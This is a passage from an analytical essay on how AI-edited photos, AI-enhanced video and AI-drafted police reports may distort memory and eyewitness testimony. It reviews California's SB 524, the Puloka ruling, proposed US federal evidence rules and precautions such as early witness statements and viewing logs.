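Neither duty covers much family photo editing. The marking duty has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the picture, and it is debatable whether removing a stranger from a beach photo counts as substantial. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a father who edits his daughter's graduation picture has no legal obligation to tell her.

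The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark, so their deadline depends on the outcome of that proposal.

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and sound that their systems create, give users the option of a visible one, and provide a free tool for detecting their content. A 2025 amendment delayed the law from the start of 2026 to 2 August that year. From January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show users the provenance information in a file, and from January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer a way to record it.

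Legislators wrote these rules mainly to prevent deception by strangers, and a mark that a platform can detect is useful for that purpose. Protecting people's memories of their own lives is a different problem, because they usually know at the time that a picture is edited and need a reminder years later.

### Therapy and self-esteem

The MIT researchers also see possible benefits in changing memories. They propose that a therapist could help a traumatized patient by showing edited pictures of the event, with upsetting details blurred or removed so that each picture is a little less distressing than the one before. They also propose that a nervous speaker could look at a picture of her last talk, edited by AI to improve her posture and gestures, and come to remember the talk as a success.

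The photograph experiment offers no evidence for either idea. It showed that people make mistakes about details of strangers' pictures, such as a street sign, which is very different from feeling less afraid of a crash. It did not measure whether anyone felt better.

Other research offers slightly more support. In 2005, Loftus and her colleagues falsely told people that strawberry ice cream had made them sick as children. Some came to believe it and said they would rather avoid the food. A false memory or belief can therefore change what people say they want, though a questionnaire answer does not show a lasting change in behavior. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that reminiscence therapy, in which older people talk about their past using pictures and other reminders, can improve mood and quality of life. That evidence does not depend on edited pictures, so it supports looking at old photographs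 more than editing them.

Eight of the 12 people in the interview study suggested, without being asked, that AI editing could help people with memory difficulties. One man added architectural models to a picture of the day he and his wife decided to build a house, and thought the models might remind him of the decision if he ever had dementia. They would be a good reminder, but they were never on the table, and with dementia he would no longer be able to tell that they had been added.

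Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare the series of pictures to exposure therapy, but graded exposure normally moves from less frightening material to more, so that patients learn they can cope with what they have been avoiding. A series that removes the frightening parts one by one could help them go on avoiding it. Therapists can also use imagery rescripting, which requires no false memory because the patient imagines a distressing event taking a different course while knowing what really happened.

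The researchers want strict safeguards, including professional supervision in therapy and full disclosure when people use edited pictures to build confidence. But if disclosure prevents false memories, it also removes any benefit that depends on them. If it doesn't, patients who agreed to look at a few edited pictures may come to misremember their own past, and a crime victim among them may later have to describe that past to the police.

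## Witnesses, police reports and court evidence

An honest witness can give false testimony if something has changed her memory since the event. Pataranutaporn and colleagues worry that AI-edited pictures will change witnesses' memories in this way. They illustrate the danger with a wrongful conviction from the early 1980s that did not involve altered pictures.

### The Steve Titus case

One evening in 1980, police stopped Steve Titus after he had been to a restaurant in Seattle, because his car resembled the one a rapist had driven earlier that night. He also fit the rapist's general description. Officers later showed the victim a set of photographs that included his, and she said, "That one's the closest." At the trial she pointed to Titus and testified that she was "absolutely positive". According to Criminal Legal News, no physical evidence tied him to the crime, but the jury convicted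 him.

Another man later pleaded guilty to four rapes, including this one. A reporter won a Pulitzer Prize in 1982 for his articles on the case. Forejustice's *Wrongly Convicted Database Record* adds that Titus died of a heart attack in February 1985, aged 35, three weeks before the start of his $20 million lawsuit against the Port of Seattle. His son settled the lawsuit the next year for $2.6 million.

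It is less clear why the victim became so certain. Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame suggestive identification procedures and information she received from the police. Go1's *The Wrongful Conviction of Steve Titus 1981*, a summary of an interview with Loftus, says only that positive feedback or cues may have made her certain. Such feedback made witnesses more certain in Wells and Bradfield's experiment with the gunman video.

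The MIT researchers never measured anyone's confidence before the altered pictures appeared, so their study did not show that false stories on social media could inflate a witness's initially low confidence, although they write that it did. The Titus case is still a useful warning that a hesitant choice can become certain testimony, and that a jury needs to know how confident the witness was the first time.

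### A picture the witness finds online

Suppose a woman sees a fight outside a bar. That night on social media, she sees a bystander's photograph of the fight, edited to add a knife. When the police interview her a week later, she says she saw a knife.

The MIT photograph experiment is the closest test of this situation, but its participants saw two photographs that were identical except for the edit. The woman saw a real fight, and the bystander's photograph probably shows it from a different angle than hers, so she has less reason to confuse the two. The participants also answered within minutes and had nothing at stake.

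Other differences could make a real witness easier to mislead. She may have been frightened and seen the fight for only a few seconds. Afterwards, she may see the same altered picture many times, along with comments from people who are sure about the knife. No experiment with AI edits has combined a live event, repeated exposure and a delay, so the size of the risk is unknown.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also mention jurors who have seen altered pictures of a crime. Jurors did not see the crime itself, so the pictures would give them a false belief about it rather than a false memory. Judges already tell jurors to avoid coverage of the case, but a witness sees such pictures before any judge is involved.

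### An image that investigators have "enhanced"

A detective may use AI software to sharpen a blurred recording, then show the result to a witness. The software can't recover detail that the camera never captured, so it adds plausible detail instead. If it turns a dark smudge in a man's hand into something like a gun, the witness may later remember seeing a gun.

The best-known ruling on enhanced video is *State v. Puloka*, from Washington State. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting that a bystander had filmed on a smartphone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the original ten-second video was already in evidence, and the defense wanted the jury to see an enhanced version as well. The defense's expert argued that the original was blurred and low in resolution.

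Judge Leroy McCullogh excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. The defense had used Topaz Labs software, which is popular with film-makers. Washington courts ask whether the relevant experts accept a new technique. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that the judge treated forensic video analysts as the relevant experts, and they had not accepted this one. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* adds that nobody has validated most consumer enhancement tools for forensic use.

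McCullogh also feared "a muddling of eyewitness testimony", according to the ruling quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). This is close to the concern about memory, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and this one was about what the jury could watch, not whether a detective could show a witness a sharpened image during an interview.

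Nobody seems to have tested whether enhancement software distorts witnesses' memories. The notice in the MIT experiment described the pictures as AI-enhanced, but the researchers had chosen each change in order to ask about it. Most of the false details that a sharpening tool adds may be irrelevant to a case. In the robbery study by Chan and colleagues, a supposed police source misled people, though in words and on the researchers' instructions. An investigator who shows a witness an enhanced picture combines both influences, because the picture supplies a detail and its use by the police suggests that they believe it.

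### A police report drafted by AI

Axon, a large supplier of body cameras to police, sells Draft One, which uses a camera's audio to write the first draft of an officer's report. The officer then edits and signs the report. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls Draft One the most popular product of its kind and says Axon has spread it by bundling it with its other equipment. Some tools also analyze the video.

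An officer who reads the draft before recalling the event may absorb its mistakes. The crash experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno is fairly similar, since a wrong road sign in an AI-written summary cut accuracy from 83.6% to 44.8%. But its participants had only watched a short clip a day or two earlier and could not replay it. An officer may be less susceptible because she takes part in the event, may write the report on the same shift, and can often replay the recording. She could also be more susceptible, because she may handle several similar calls in a week and will probably reread the report before a trial months later.

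A draft based on sound can miss actions that nobody mentions. If a suspect silently reaches into his pocket, the software may leave the movement out or guess at it from what the officer shouts next.

A mistake in a shared draft could also make two officers agree. The crash results give a rough idea of how much this matters, assuming the two officers answered independently and were as accurate as the participants.

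| | Both right | Both wrong | Share of agreeing pairs who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read an accurate summary | 70% | 3% | 96% |
| Both read the same wrong summary | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Jurors reasonably treat agreement between two witnesses as a sign that both are right, but in this example, two witnesses who agreed after a shared error would more often be wrong.

### What California requires

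Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524, California's law regulating police reports written with generative AI, on 10 October 2025. It took effect at the start of 2026. Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* called California the first state to require disclosure of AI use in these reports, though EFF says Utah also has a law.

LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains that every page of a report written in whole or in part by AI must name the program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report, and the department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final version. The department must also keep a record of who created the report and which footage the software used. An analysis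 by the California Legislature (2025) adds that an AI draft does not count as the officer's official statement, and that the law restricts what vendors can do with the data.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Its director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that "police narratives become the default truth" too often. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, officers may trust the software too much and review its drafts less critically.

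The duty to keep the first draft is the most useful part of the law for questions about memory. A defense lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and see which details the software introduced. If the officer testifies to a brown jacket that appears in the draft but not in the footage, the lawyer can question the officer about it. But the lawyer can't learn from the draft what the officer remembered before reading it. The officer's signature does not help much either, because an officer whose memory has come to match the draft will sincerely confirm that the draft is correct.

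In federal criminal cases, the hearsay rules generally prevent prosecutors from using a police report in place of the officer's testimony. The officer testifies in person, and may have reread the report that morning.

### Proposed federal rules on AI evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to the rules for US federal courts, has studied AI for more than three years. It has drafted two rules, and neither is in force.

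Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a facial-recognition match. If a human expert presents such a result, Rule 702 already requires reliable methods. Rule 707 would apply the same standard when a party instead calls a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The latest draft, printed in full in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system and would require the party to give notice.

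The draft of Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. At present, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and a witness who recognizes the scene is usually sufficient. The draft would add two steps:

1. The opponent must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item, wholly or partly, with generative AI. Merely calling it a deepfake would not do.
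2. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts. On 7 May 2026 it revised the text but decided to consult technical experts before going further. It had not published Rule 901(c) and planned to hold it in reserve until courts needed it. On 15 October it heard a panel on deepfakes in Boston. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

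One reason for waiting is that federal judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes. Of the 931 judges who responded to a survey in January 2026, only 15 said that a litigant had challenged a picture or recording as a deepfake. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that this count misses fakes nobody questioned. He describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has shown that the informant used AI.

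People are also poor at spotting fakes. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarizes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, tried to tell real images, videos, sound clips and texts from AI-generated ones. They did slightly worse than chance. Legal training did not help, and participants' confidence gave little indication of whether they were right.

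Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that a committee in Ontario, Canada, was also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The text was due that month.

### What an authenticity check misses

These proposals apply to items that someone offers in court. When the woman who saw the altered picture of the bar fight testifies about a knife, there is no file for anyone to examine. The lawyers may not know that the picture exists. She may have forgotten it, or may remember it without realizing that her memory of the knife came from it.

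Pataranutaporn and colleagues want courtroom presentation tools and body-camera footage systems to include AI detectors, to keep altered pictures out of evidence. Even a perfect detector would not change the testimony of a witness who had already seen an altered picture. If an expert later proved that the picture was fake, the court would still have to work out what she had originally seen, and she might no longer be able to say.

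An authenticity check can also depend on the memory that the fake has altered. Lawyers often authenticate a photograph by asking a witness whether it accurately shows the scene. Someone who now remembers the altered version will say that it does. In its note on Rule 901(c), the committee warns that a person with knowledge "may well think that the item is genuine". It treats this as a reason to demand more proof about the item, but does not consider that the item may have altered the witness's memory.

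The seriousness of the problem depends on what the witness has to recognize. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction based partly on a video of a man sexually abusing a sleeping woman. Brown (2026) explains in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the woman authenticated the video by identifying her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. She had been asleep, so the video could not replace a memory of the abuse, and she would have known her own bedroom well. A witness who has to confirm where five strangers stood during a fight has much less to rely on.

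### Protecting a witness's account

Researchers on eyewitness testimony distinguish between conditions that nobody can change afterwards, such as distance and lighting, and those that investigators control. The Association for Psychological Science, which credits this distinction to the psychologist Gary Wells, says investigators control the lineup instructions, the choice of the other people in the lineup, and whether the officer running it knows who the suspect is. Police also control which pictures they show a witness. They can't control what she sees on her phone, but they can interview her quickly and ask what she has seen.

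Three precautions would cover most of the risk.

| | Picture found online | Enhanced image | AI-drafted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the account first | Take a statement before the witness looks for pictures | Finish the interview before showing any image | Have the officer dictate her own account before opening the draft |
| Test identification once | Hold a proper lineup early and record the witness's confidence | Show no sharpened picture of the suspect before the lineup | Hold any lineup before the officer reads a description of the suspect |
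| Log what the witness has seen | Ask what she has seen and save copies | Keep the original, the enhanced version and the time of viewing | Keep the first draft and the time the officer opened it |

#### Recording first

An early statement gives the court something to compare with later testimony, but studies disagree on whether it also protects the witness's memory. In *Protecting Against Misleading Post-event Information with a Self-Administered Interview* (2012), Gabbert, Hope and colleagues found that people who wrote a detailed account soon after an event were better at resisting false details later. But in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (2009), Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that people who took a recall test right after watching a television episode were more likely to report false details they heard afterwards. Perhaps the test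 made them pay more attention when the details it covered came up again.

The precaution is worthwhile either way. If the woman's first statement mentions no knife and her testimony does, the lawyers can ask what happened in between. The first statement must be detailed, though, since a short one may leave out the knife only because nobody asked about weapons.

#### Testing once

Wixted, Wells, Loftus and Garrett (2021) argue in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that a lineup changes a witness's memory of the suspect. The first lineup makes the suspect's face familiar, so at the next one the witness may recognize it from the earlier lineup instead of from the crime. A later identification can therefore add no new evidence, even when the witness is confident. In the Titus case, the victim's first choice of photograph was the useful test. When she identified him in court, she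 had already seen his picture, and he was the man on trial.

An altered or sharpened picture of a suspect could do the same damage as an extra lineup. If a witness has already seen the suspect's picture online, even the first lineup no longer tests only her memory of the crime. Police can't undo that, but they can find out whether it happened and tell the court.

#### Keeping a log

Nobody seems to have tested whether such a log improves verdicts. Its main weakness is that it depends on witnesses remembering what they saw online, and people often lose track of where a detail came from. Police should therefore ask witnesses about this at the first interview and at each later one. They should use open questions and avoid describing particular pictures, since a description could suggest a detail.

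A log would also protect accurate witnesses. Once the MIT findings are well known, a defense lawyer can suggest that any inconvenient witness got her story from an AI-edited picture. Courts already face a version of this tactic, the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. A dated statement from before the witness saw any pictures would rebut the lawyer's suggestion.

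### Whether existing safeguards are enough

Many lawyers think courts need no new rules for AI. The US Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that Rule 707 addressed speculative future needs (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant (Lexvisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance for judges relies on authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination, which Lee (*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, 2026) describes as the tools courts already have. Mitchell thinks judges can manage for now, for example by requiring pretrial hearings on authenticity, but that deepfakes will eventually need a systemic solution.

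This position is reasonable for disputed files, since few cases have come up and the Iowa court handled a claim of fakery under ordinary rules. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagree with it on Rule 707. They told the federal committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. That is a good argument for the rule, but it has little to do with witnesses' memories.

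The same safeguards work less well for an honest witness with a false memory. Cross-examination is good at exposing lies and contradictions, but the woman from the bar fight is not lying, and her story may be consistent because she has told it the same way ever since she saw the picture. The lawyer also can't ask about the picture if he doesn't know about it.

An expert can explain to the jury that later information often changes what people report. But no expert can tell from a witness's testimony alone whether this happened to her, so the jury learns only that she could be wrong, as any witness could.

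Jury instructions have a similar limit. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested New Jersey's detailed instruction on eyewitnesses in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. Mock jurors who heard it convicted less often, but it did not help them tell strong identifications from weak ones. A general warning about AI-edited pictures would probably have the same effect, leading jurors to doubt some accurate witnesses.

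All three safeguards work better with a record. With an early statement, a cross-examiner can point to when the knife appeared. With a log, an expert can compare the witness's situation with the experiments, and a judge can give a specific warning. Federal Rule of Evidence 612 entitles the other side to see a document that a witness uses to refresh her memory on the stand, and lets the judge extend this to documents she read beforehand. An AI-drafted report could fall under that rule if someone has kept it.

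Defenders of existing law are therefore largely right about the courtroom, as long as police keep better records before a case gets there. California could close much of the gap for police reports by amending SB 524 to require officers to record a short account of their own before they open the draft. Departments may resist this because it would take up some of the time the software is meant to save. The requirement need not cover minor cases such as bicycle thefts, but it would be worth a few minutes when an officer has used force or when the case depends on what the officer saw.
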